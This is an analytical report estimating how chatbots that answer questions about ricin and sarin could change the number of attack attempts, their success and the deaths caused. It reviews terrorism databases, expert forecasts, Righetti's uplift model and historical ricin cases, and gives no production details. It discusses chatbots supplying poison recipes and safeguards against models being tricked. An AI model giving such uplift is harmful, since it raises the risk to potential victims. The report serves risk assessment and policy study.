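# Chatbot-provided recipes for ricin and sarin: their effect on attack attempts and casualties, and how to estimate it

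## How attempts and casualties differ

Ricin is a poison found naturally in castor beans. Sarin is a man-made nerve agent, which disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. Both can kill in small amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, puts both in Schedule 1, the group of chemicals under its strictest controls, according to the *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can explain much of chemistry and biology in plain language, and some users ask them about poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that puts the number in the hundreds.

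When a chatbot provides a ricin recipe, probably nothing changes in many cases, because the person was curious, writing a novel, or angry for an evening. But the recipe may lead someone to try to make a poison who would never have tried otherwise. It may also help someone succeed who would have failed, or kill more people than he otherwise would have. These effects call for different evidence, and much of the confusion about chatbots and poisons comes from using evidence of one effect as proof of another.

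Ricin poisoning does not spread from person to person, according to *Ricin*, a fact sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency, although a victim with ricin on his skin or clothes can expose people who touch him. The same is true of sarin, so deaths from either poison are limited by how many people a single release reaches. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) gives this lack of contagion as the reason toxins have limited potential for mass casualties. A contagious virus can keep spreading after its release, so estimates for AI-assisted pandemics do not apply to ricin or sarin.

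### From a question to a death

Several steps separate a chatbot query from a death, and people drop out at each one. A query becomes part of a plot when there is evidence that someone intends and plans to use an agent, even if they haven't made anything. An attempt begins with a physical step towards making or using the agent to harm someone. For an attempt to kill, the attacker usually has to produce a working agent, then use it on people, and those people have to die of it. The conversion rate is the share of people asking a chatbot about a poison who go on to make an attempt. It is hard to observe because people who ask and then lose interest don't appear in police records.

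The later steps are better documented. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the databases of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The main one holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which non-state actors with an ideological motive pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. The plotters used an agent or tried to in 284 events, and gave up or were stopped by the authorities before that point in the other 309, just over half. Of the 284 attacks, 159 appear to have injured someone and 65 (23 per cent) have known deaths. The paper gives the latter share as 31.3 per cent, which does not match its count. Known deaths total 546, or about two per attack, and the death toll is unknown for 28 attacks.

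The counts cover all agents, most of them ordinary toxic chemicals, and at least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, so these figures are not the odds facing one person with a recipe for ricin. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, START's "plot/pursuit" class ranges from a group discussing an agent to a failed effort to acquire one, so it includes some cases that this report counts as attempts. Binder's "success" column gives the share of events that became attacks, whether or not the attack hurt anyone.

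So many drop out partly because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that this skill is a greater barrier to biological weapons than getting hold of the material. Their argument applies less to ricin than to a virus, because it rests mostly on how living organisms change and behave unpredictably, and they place ricin sent by mail at the simple end of the range. The barrier is higher for sarin. Ackerman and Jacome write that nerve agents require more advanced training, both for the maker's own safety and for effective use. They add that the scale of harm depends almost wholly on how well the attacker delivers the agent, and that delivery is often a further obstacle for non-state groups after production.

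A recipe helps with only some steps in this chain. If people were stopped by a lack of written instructions, supplying them will matter a great deal. If people mostly fail in the lab, in delivery, or because they talk to an informant, better instructions will bring more of them to the step where they fail. Removing a step altogether would be more serious. Using a simple model, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) find in *Who Should We Fear More* that as an attack requires fewer steps, the many weak actors can quickly overtake the few strong ones as its likely source.

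### Three ways for deaths to rise

The attempt rate is the number of attempts per year in a stated population, such as one country. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker uses a working agent on people. Severity is the average number of deaths per successful use, including the rare uses that kill very many people. The product of the three is the expected number of deaths per year.

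The attempt rate, the success rate and severity can each change while the other two stay the same. The attempt rate rises if someone who would have given up at the first confusing web page finds the chatbot's version easy to follow and makes an attempt, even if he fails as most others do. The success rate rises if the same few people try as before, but the chatbot helps one of them past an error that would have left him with a harmless product. Severity rises if the number of attempts and the share that work stay the same, but an attacker who would have poisoned one person poisons several. The invented figures below show the three changes side by side.

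| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful uses a year | Deaths per use | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 20 | 10% | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Attempt rate doubles | 40 | 10% | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Success rate doubles | 20 | 20% | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Severity doubles | 20 | 10% | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Deaths double in all three cases, but the other observable effects differ. Police would see twice as many suspects in the first case and no more than usual in the other two. A laboratory study of whether novices do better with a chatbot could detect a change in the success rate, but not in how many people want to try.

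The three will often change together, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose the chatbot draws in 20 new people who are less able than the original 20, and only 2 per cent of them succeed. Attempts double to 40 and successful uses rise from 2 to 2.4, so deaths rise by a fifth if severity stays the same, even though the success rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent. A run of clumsy, failed plots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do no harm, because clumsy people are the ones easy instructions would bring in.

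### What the same person could have done anyway

Uplift is how much access to the chatbot changes risk, compared with what the same people could do without it. An accurate answer about ricin is not by itself uplift, because people already had search engines, books and knowledgeable acquaintances. Lentzos and colleagues say that much, if not all, of the relevant information is available to anyone with above-average search skills, and Pearl judges that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which covers the same Wall Street Journal story, leaves open whether fast, tailored answers create a new risk or only make old information easier to find.

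A chatbot could still provide uplift even though the information exists elsewhere, because finding it takes "above-average search skills", which half the population lacks. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, accepts that the physical constraints remain, but points out that chatbots, unlike books, answer follow-up questions and keep track of a conversation over several sessions. The uplift could be nil for a trained chemist and considerable for someone who would have given up after ten minutes of searching. It could also be negative if the chatbot gives wrong answers. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of language models in chemistry, warns that they invent reactions and give false safety advice, and a would-be poisoner who trusts such an answer may do worse than he would have with a good book.

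A plotter's use of a chatbot also doesn't prove that it gave him any uplift. Alexe describes a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025, in which a doctor had consulted both ordinary search engines and a chatbot and had not yet managed to isolate ricin. We can't tell from this case alone whether the chatbot helped him more than the search engines did.

The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, finds Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models that anyone can already download and run. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release one more model, but it is little help in estimating the effect of chatbots as a class. If ten successive models each add slightly to the capability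 of the one before, each may be judged immaterial while nobody measures the total. Estimating the effect of the whole class requires a comparison with search engines, books and human advisers, along with the base rate of ricin and sarin attacks before chatbots.

### Substitution

Some people who turn to poison would otherwise have attacked by another method. This substitution can make a rise in poison attempts look worse than it is. Suppose a man planning a shooting switches to ricin because a chatbot's answers convince him he can make it. The number of ricin attempts goes up by one, but the total number of attacks stays the same. If the ricin fails, as it usually has, fewer people die than if he had carried out the shooting.

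The best evidence that plotters switch weapons shows them moving in the opposite direction, from poison to conventional weapons. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. One couple living in the UK planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney switched from a chemical plan to a bomb on an aircraft, then back to a chemical when the bomb plan failed. The 12 include only confirmed cases, so the true number could be higher. Binder also suspects that some people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first looked into poisons and dropped the idea without anyone noticing.

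He concludes in a footnote that a government might reasonably decide not to push plotters away from a poison if the bomb they would turn to is more likely to work. The same logic applies to a chatbot that refuses. A poison attack's effect on total deaths is its own toll minus the toll of whatever attack it replaced, and that difference may be negative for plotters who are set on killing and have other means.

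For some people, a gun may be no substitute for poison. These include people fascinated by poisons of all types, such as Denys Ray Hughes and Thomas Leahy, two Americans mentioned by Ackerman and Jacome, and someone who wants to kill a relative and have it pass for an illness. If a chatbot's answer moves people like these to act, their attempts add to the total number of attacks instead of replacing attacks with guns.

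### What attempts cost when few or none die

Counting only mass-casualty attacks, defined here as those with ten or more deaths, would leave out most poisonings. Georgi Markov, the Bulgarian writer who died of ricin poisoning after an attack in London in 1978, was the only victim, and most poisonings by a spouse or colleague also have a single victim. START's main database also excludes ordinary crime. In a separate, smaller collection of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, Binder counts 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, or about 50 injuries per death. All the biological cases in that collection involved toxins, and 69 per cent of those cases involved ricin.

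A failed attempt can also do harm. The maker may poison himself or the people he lives with. Ricin poisoning has no cure, only supportive care, so even a suspected exposure can put someone in hospital for observation. When the authorities suspect a ricin release, they test the surroundings and, according to CDC, may also check people living nearby for signs of poisoning. Buildings close while this goes on. The police have to treat a plot as serious before they know whether the product would have worked, and many of the 309 events in START's database that never became attacks took up investigators' time. Attempts also cause fear, which is the purpose for some attackers. Ackerman and Jacome note that attacks far too small to count as mass destruction can still be disruptive and psychologically potent.

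A chatbot that increased only the number of incompetent attempts might therefore do real damage without raising the death toll. Anyone who says that chatbots have "no effect" on poison attacks should specify whether they mean attempts or casualties.

### The rare attack that outweighs the rest

Severity is an average, so a single event can dominate it. In a hypothetical country, poisoners kill ten people a year, one at a time, and there is also a one-in-fifty chance each year of a release that kills a thousand. The small cases account for ten expected deaths a year and the large one for twenty. A researcher with ten years of data would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no large release, and in that case would estimate expected deaths at a third of their true value. If a chatbot doubled the chance of the large attack, expected deaths would rise from 30 to 50 a year, but the increase would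 probably be undetectable in the statistics for decades.

This is why some analysts worry about AI and weapons even though the record is thin. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that if the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. That figure depends on contagion. Ricin and sarin are not contagious, so the worst attacks with them would kill fewer people. The deadliest clear case of a sarin attack by a non-state group is the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people and injured more than 1,000.

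We cannot estimate precisely from past events how much shorter it would be. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, described catastrophic terrorism as a field with a sparse historical record, or none, from which to build predictive models. *Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events with Applications to the Food Industry* projected another attack on the scale of Tokyo by 2009, assuming that recent trends would continue, but they did not. By Binder's count, ideologically motivated events have been in general decline since about 2000.

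A record with no mass-casualty attacks can also mislead, by making the risk look smaller than it is. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties. If each of 40 plots had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of causing mass casualties, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none did. The record makes a high chance per plot, such as one in ten, hard to believe. But 40 plots are too few to distinguish one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, and that difference could affect expected deaths more than all the smaller cases together.

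## Risk models and expert forecasts

When an attack has happened too seldom to count, analysts break it into steps and multiply them together. The hope is that some of the steps are common enough to study even if the whole sequence is not. For a poison, the formula is:

expected deaths per year = people at risk of attacking × share who attempt in a year × success rate × mean deaths per success

The product of the first two terms is the attempt rate, and the last term is severity. The people at risk can be a whole country or only its violent extremists, as long as the share who attempt is measured in the same group.

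A chatbot can change any of the terms. If the population stays the same, its total effect is a product of three ratios, each comparing the world with the chatbot to the world without it:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = attempt ratio × success ratio × severity ratio

A ratio of 1 means no change. If all three ratios are 1.5, deaths rise to about 3.4 times their old level. The success ratio can fall below 1 if a chatbot draws in enough beginners, as in the earlier example.

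To allow for substitution, the deaths that the replaced attacks would have caused have to come off the total:

net extra deaths = deaths before × (product of the ratios − 1) − people who switch to poison × deaths each would have caused by other means

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two people a year attempt a poisoning, 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success kills one person. Expected deaths are 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 a year, or one death every five years on average. If a chatbot doubles the number of attempts and changes nothing else, it adds 0.2 expected deaths a year, bringing the total to 0.4.

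Suppose instead that it doubles the success rate, and that 1 per cent of successes kill 500 people while the rest still kill one. The mean is then about 6 deaths per success, so expected deaths are 2 × 0.2 × 6, or about 2.4 a year.

The doubled success rate accounts for only a factor of two in the twelvefold rise, and the 500-death attacks account for the other factor of six. The rise therefore doesn't prove that help with making a poison is far worse than encouragement to try. If attacks that large were already possible before the chatbot, the true starting figure was 1.2 deaths a year, and doubling the attempts would have done as much harm as doubling the success rate. Raising the success rate does more harm than raising attempts by the same proportion only if the same help also makes successful attacks deadlier. At these rates, an attack that kills 500 would happen about once in 250 years,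 so no country's records could be used to check the 1 per cent figure.

Total deaths can fall even when poison deaths rise, because some attackers would otherwise have used a deadlier method. In the first case, the chatbot leads to two more attempts and 0.2 more poison deaths a year. If one in ten of the additional attackers would otherwise have carried out a shooting or bombing that killed two people on average, the switch prevents 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 deaths a year. Total deaths then fall by 0.2 a year, although poison deaths double.

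### Righetti's model of a lone attacker with a virus

Righetti, whose estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year was cited earlier, wrote his model for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers only individuals or groups of up to five who build a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He splits the world's potential attackers into biologists with a laboratory-based ("wet-lab") PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Where a cell below has three figures, they refer to these groups in that order.

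| Parameter | Without AI help | With AI help | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | the same | High |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.05% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Low |
| Share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 65% / 26% / 26% | the same | Medium |
| Share who try in a year, per million people | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Low |
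| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Mean deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The number of people is the most reliable input. Righetti starts with US degree statistics, adjusts for savings and for how long ago people trained, and multiplies by about four to get a worldwide figure.

Estimates of laboratory success are much less certain. Twelve experts in an earlier study put novices' chance of success at between 0 and 5 per cent. Righetti's survey implied about 1 per cent for STEM graduates, and a rough calculation from error rates in other technical work gave 0.02 per cent. He settled on 1 per cent. The result depends heavily on how long people persist. By his estimate, of the people who put in one month of work, 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Survey respondents thought most of the graduates who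 succeeded would have kept going for at least a year. An AI system would therefore change the overall rate much only if it helped the many who give up after three to six months.

The third row covers getting materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught", but his calculation uses it as the share who get through this stage. To estimate it, he looked at how often terrorists and criminals succeed at other things, including heists and attempts to kill US presidents. In START's database he counts 21 successes among 82 cases involving individuals, or 26 per cent. Those cases include plots that never reached a physical step, so the figure isn't a success rate as this report defines it. He also cites studies of lone attackers in which between a fifth and three-quarters revealed something about their plans beforehand.

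Willingness to try is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti defines trying as at least a month of serious work and compares it with other kinds of violence, such as serial murder, mass shootings and suicide by airline pilots, all of which he thinks are probably more than ten times as common. In the main text, he settles on a rate of 0.03 per million a year for STEM graduates, or one in 33 million. In the appendix, he reviews much of the same evidence and concludes that the rate is one in a billion, about thirty times lower. He doesn't explain the difference.

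He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that known designs could spread between people, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks one that does, and an 80 per cent chance that the outbreak then takes off. He rounds the product up to 20 per cent. He bases the death toll on the history of natural pandemics.

### What AI help changes in the model

Righetti considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of STEM graduates in a randomised trial to make an influenza virus within three months. He also assumes that AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory, and that no safeguards are added. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

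The attack-planning condition has no visible effect on these numbers. Righetti leaves the third row unchanged because he expects two effects to roughly cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the people newly able to make a virus would be less capable than those who already could. The increase from 0.05 to 1 per cent for people without a STEM degree matters more. This group makes up nearly half of the newly capable population, although the trial in the scenario would test only graduates. In the footnote on his changes, Righetti gives reasons for the new figures for PhDs and graduates, but not for the 1 per cent figure.

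In the same footnote, Righetti explains why he doubles the share who try among people without a wet-lab PhD. He reasons that more of them may be willing to try if they know that an AI system greatly improves their chances. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for a factor of two rather than 1.1 or ten.

Multiplying Righetti's central figures by hand gives a yearly epidemic chance of 0.15 per cent before AI help and 1.1 per cent after, close to the results of his simulations. If the share who try stayed at its old level, the second figure would drop to about 0.7 per cent, so nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption made in one sentence of a footnote. Yet if the share who try doubled and nobody became more skilled, the chance would rise only from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent. Doubling the number who try matters mainly once many more of them can succeed. Righetti finds the same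 interaction when he varies laboratory success and willingness together for STEM graduates, and he warns that leaving it out could seriously underestimate the risk.

His results can also be rearranged to fit the three ratios. He multiplies only the number of people who would succeed by the share who try, so his totals leave out failed attempts. If the same rates held for everyone in his three groups, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI help and 5.2 with it, and the success rate would rise from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. The attempt ratio is then 2, the success ratio 3.7 and the severity ratio 1, which together produce the sevenfold rise he reports. The police would see twice as many plotters, but nearly all would still fail.

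The death figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from Righetti's simulations, whereas an expected value is normally a mean. Multiplying his central estimate of 0.15 per cent by his mean death toll of 2.5 million gives 3,750, almost twice the published 2,000. Medians make this kind of risk look smaller than it is because the worst outcomes are so much worse than the typical one. Righetti's abstract on the GovAI website has different figures, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

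### The reviewers' estimates

Righetti paid six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) to read a draft and enter their own estimates into the model. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who founded START's unconventional weapons division, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats. Across all 11, the median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent with AI help, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

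The six experts alone saw less danger in AI than he did. Their median estimate of the number of people able to make a virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose to nearly a million. Their median for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, and their median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to only 7,000. The chance triples while deaths rise by two-fifths because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the two medians need not rise in proportion.

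The reviewers' overall agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it seems. They had read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Their individual answers were also far apart, and for several parameters one reviewer's whole 90 per cent range lay outside another's. Uncertainty grew with each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousand for deaths.

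### Which parts apply to ricin and sarin

Righetti names chemical weapons among the dangers his model leaves out, and says that other threats need separate analysis. The first four rows of his table still have counterparts for a toxin or a nerve agent, since an attacker must have the means, have or acquire the skill, avoid being caught and want to attack.

His estimates of persistence and detection apply best to ricin and sarin, because he took much of the evidence from bombers, gunmen and other terrorists who had nothing to do with viruses. One obstacle no longer applies, because the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA doesn't stop someone from making ricin or sarin.

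The skill figures don't apply to ricin or sarin. They describe a virus as complex as influenza, and the relevant training for sarin is in chemistry. The size of the uplift doesn't apply either, because it depends on the initial success rate. A success rate of 1 per cent can rise elevenfold, but if a tenth of the people attempting a simpler poison already succeed, a chatbot could raise that rate at most tenfold, and only if everyone succeeded.

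The share of people who try would also need a new estimate, because Righetti counts only those who want to start an epidemic. That excludes, for example, a man who wants to poison his wife. For ricin he mentions about eight public incidents in the US this century, or 0.3 a year, though some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Among the 210 million Americans of working age, 0.3 a year is one person in 700 million. His rate for ordinary people trying to build an epidemic virus, a much harder and stranger project, is one in 100 million. That rate is too high unless most ricin plotters never come to public notice or Americans are unusually uninterested in ricin.

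The last two rows have no counterpart for ricin or sarin. Neither is contagious, so there is no take-off, and deaths in natural pandemics can't be used to estimate how many people a release of sarin would kill. Righetti's appendix cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, mostly in attacks with anthrax, salmonella or ricin. The count leaves out chemical attacks, so it excludes the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Righetti calculates that reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten bioterrorist attacks annually, each killing more than 100 people. He thinks this unlikely, partly because society would respond after the first few. He adds that someone who wants to kill 100 people can use explosives, which is the substitution problem again.

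The last two rows greatly affect the number of extra deaths. If each successful attack killed ten people and went no further, with everything else in his model unchanged, expected deaths would rise from 0.08 to 0.56 a year worldwide. That is still a sevenfold rise, but it adds about half a death a year instead of 12,000. This is not an estimate for ricin, since the attempt and skill figures are for viruses.

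Righetti rates the evidence for only two of his model's inputs highly, the number of people and the size of an epidemic, and the second is useless for modelling poisons. The overall values for his other parameters are subjective judgements, as he states in the appendix, even where he drew on case counts or surveys. A model for ricin or sarin would have some data that his lacks, such as counts of actual attacks, but someone would still have to judge how many more people would attempt attacks if attacks became easier.

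### The Lugar survey

When modellers lack data, they ask experts, so it matters how well experts have forecast this kind of attack. The best-known test is a survey by Richard Lugar, a US senator who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. People often cite it as showing that experts saw a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. In 2005, CBS News reported the figure as the experts' own conclusion, and Righetti does the same.

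The experts were never asked for that number. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, put a separate question for each type of weapon:

| Event within five years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 16.4% |
| A "major" biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 19.7% |
| A "major" chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 20.1% |
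| A dirty bomb that affects a major portion of a city | 25% | 27.1% |

Lugar warned that the four risks were not independent and that no formula could simply compound them, but he wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70 per cent over ten. He didn't explain how he reached these figures. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives similar results, 48 per cent for five years and 67 per cent for ten. If the same conditions would make all four attacks more likely, the combined risk is lower than this, though it can't be less than the 25 per cent for the dirty bomb alone.

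Later writers changed the survey's questions as well as the answer when citing it. One paper, quoted in a Johns Hopkins APL (2024) review of how the literature has used the survey, presents the nuclear question as being about an attack on the United States. It then uses the result to discuss how much defence spending is justified.

Sarin falls under the chemical question, and the answers to it varied widely, with little sign of shared knowledge. Three respondents put the chance over ten years at zero, and three put it at 100 per cent. Fourteen said 5 per cent or less, and fourteen said 60 per cent or more. The median was 15 per cent for both five and ten years, which would imply no risk in the second five years.

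The sample may have leaned towards alarm. Lugar sent the survey to 132 people whose opinions he valued and got 85 replies. He said it was not a scientific poll. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending to stop the spread of these weapons, 66 thought their country spent too little and none thought it spent too much.

No nuclear attack, mass-casualty biological attack or city-scale dirty bomb occurred in the next five years. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, noted with a year left that the world had avoided the worst cases and that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the estimates to prove right. It is less clear whether there was a major chemical attack, because the survey question defined neither "major" nor "numerous". Insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine tanks to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, and many people died, mostly from the explosions. *A review of the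 question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists the survey, without qualification, among the most notorious predictions of a mass-casualty attack that experts made after the Tokyo subway attack.

But a single miss is too little evidence to dismiss expert forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an attack within five years a 50 per cent chance, another gives it 5 per cent, and no attack happens. The first gave this outcome a 50 per cent chance and the second gave it 95 per cent, so the result favours the second by less than two to one. The spread of the experts' answers is a better reason to distrust the forecasts, because people whose estimates range from zero to 100 per cent can't all have been drawing on the same useful information.

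### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

The main recent survey is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study of AI and epidemics by Bridget Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. It collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

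The questions were far more precise than Lugar's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents gave forecasts for 2028, with a numerical threshold for deaths and under defined conditions. However, the event has a higher death threshold than the one in Righetti's model and isn't limited to lone attackers. Righetti also suspects that respondents were counting laboratory accidents, which would help explain why their baseline is twice his.

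The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their models harder to trick and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The experts gave no separate figure for each measure in that scenario, so we can't tell how much of the benefit they expected from making models harder to trick, which is the only one of the two measures that would apply to ricin and sarin.

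Righetti used answers from the same survey on how many people would try to build an epidemic weapon, but gave them little weight. Two respondents had in effect said that one person in a thousand would try in a given year, which he called absurd. Even knowledgeable people find it hard to tell one in a million from one in a billion, and an estimate of attacks with a rarely used poison depends heavily on that difference.

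Forecasters do better on questions about outcomes that will soon be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of Active Site's randomised trial of how language models affect people's laboratory work. The superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. Part of this may be conformity, since they had also seen one another's forecasts.

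The respondents also expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future laboratory trial found that language models made participants five times as likely to succeed. This is compatible with the formula, in which deaths rise in proportion to the success rate, because the formula applies to each group of attackers separately. On Righetti's central figures, about three-quarters of the baseline risk comes from biologists with PhDs. If everyone else became five times as likely to succeed and the share who try stayed the same, his model would also give almost exactly a doubling.

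Most people who attempt ricin attacks, by contrast, are probably amateurs, so there is no large group of experts whose contribution to the risk stays the same while novices improve. A fivefold gain for novices could then mean nearly five times as many successful poisonings, if their success rate was low enough to begin with and the trial tested the step at which they usually fail.

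## The record of ricin and nerve-agent attacks

The formula for expected deaths needs starting values from before chatbots existed. Ricin has enough past cases for a rough estimate of these values. For sarin, there is little evidence apart from the case of one Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo.

Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents with no mass casualties. The count comes from *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (Roul, 2025), a four-page commentary that India's Manohar Parrikar Institute published five days after the arrests in Gujarat. Roul runs a separate research group in New Delhi, and the institute states that the views are not its own. He doesn't list the cases, give a source for the number or define a plot or an incident. He names about a dozen examples, including Iraq's state weapons programme.

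He doesn't define mass casualties either, but the cases he describes include only one death, so any threshold above one gives the same answer. The missing list is a bigger problem, because nobody can check what he counted.

### Why the counts differ

Other counts of ricin cases explain their methods in more detail. *What Can We Glean from a Bean* (Kiesel, 2019) identifies 46 incidents in which someone acquired or used ricin, based on journal articles, news reports and court records. *Barely lethal* (Blair, 2013) draws on an unpublished study by the Federation of American Scientists and on data from START. Two months earlier, START had issued a background report, *Ricin Letters Mailed to President and Senator* (Pinson, Johns and Ackerman, 2013). START's later databases provide two more counts.

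| Count | Period | Ricin cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roul | 1978–2025 | over 40 | "Plots or incidents", undefined |
| Kiesel | 1978–2019 | 46 | Acquisition or use, any motive |
| Federation of American Scientists, cited by Blair | 1983–2013 | 37 | Incidents, undefined |
| Pinson and colleagues | 1990–2011 | 21 | Ideological motive only |
| START's main database, 2022 edition | 1990–2020 | 51 | Ideological motive, ricin among the intended agents |
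| START's criminal collection, from percentages in Binder | mostly 2014–2023 | about 20 | Criminal motive only |

The last two rows alone total about 70 cases. They should overlap little, since START built the criminal collection for cases its main database excludes. Roul's count of "over 40" is therefore probably too low, even though it covers more years than any other count.

Motive explains much of the spread. Kiesel could credibly tie 19 of her 46 incidents to terrorism. Another 19 were unrelated to it, and 8 were unclear. Murder was the most common motive after terrorism, with ten cases. A terrorism database leaves out most of these, sometimes including famous ones. According to Binder, four of the five toxin attacks aimed at a US president since 2012 are missing from START's main database because they were plainly criminal.

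The counts also depend on how thoroughly researchers have searched. START counted 21 ideological ricin cases for 1990–2011 and later counted 51 for 1990–2020. Unless 30 new plots arose in nine years, some of the increase must come from older cases that researchers found later or reclassified. Binder says his team searched back to January 2000 for events that earlier searches had missed. In 2013, Blair gave START's total for 1990–2011 as 20, while Pinson and colleagues gave it as 21.

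Sources also differ in what they count as one incident. In the spring of 2013, three Americans in separate cases were suspected of mailing ricin letters. Blair and news reports from the time describe about 11 letters in all. A researcher could record these as one wave, three cases or 11 attacks. Roul treats it as one case with two senders and leaves out the third.

Some entries involve no ricin at all. Pilch (2020), in *The Threat and Control of Ricin as a Weapon*, notes at least five criminal investigations in about five years, one of which turned out to be an international hoax. Roul lists the plot that British police announced in London in January 2003, but government scientists found no ricin in the flat. The jury convicted one man of conspiring to cause a public nuisance and acquitted four others. START criticises most earlier datasets for being too inclusive in this way, because their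 compilers treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether an event had happened.

Stings are harder to classify. In two of Kiesel's cases, someone tried to buy ricin on the dark web from an undercover FBI agent. Both count as attempts under this report's definition because the buyer took a physical step. But neither case shows whether the buyer could have made the poison, which is the step a recipe would help with.

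The counts miss an unknown number of cases. In 2011, the FBI arrested Jeff Boyd Levenderis after a coffee can of ricin was found in his foreclosed house in Ohio. According to CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts*, he admitted making it ten years earlier. Without the foreclosure, his case might not appear in any database. Murders could be missing too. Aquila and Sacco (2026) say in *Medico-legal aspects of fatal ricin poisoning* that there has not been enough research on how often doctors misdiagnose ricin poisoning.

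The record also has a geographic gap. The United States accounts for 62 per cent of START's criminal cases across all agents, which Binder attributes to American court records being relatively open. Countries that keep such files closed may have as many would-be poisoners per head.

### Who used ricin, and what came of it

| Case | Actor | Aim | Stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgi Markov, London, 1978 | Bulgarian secret service | Kill a dissident | Use | One death |
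| Minnesota Patriots Council, 1991 | Four members of an anti-government group | Kill law enforcement officials | Made a small amount | Convictions in 1994–95, nobody hurt |
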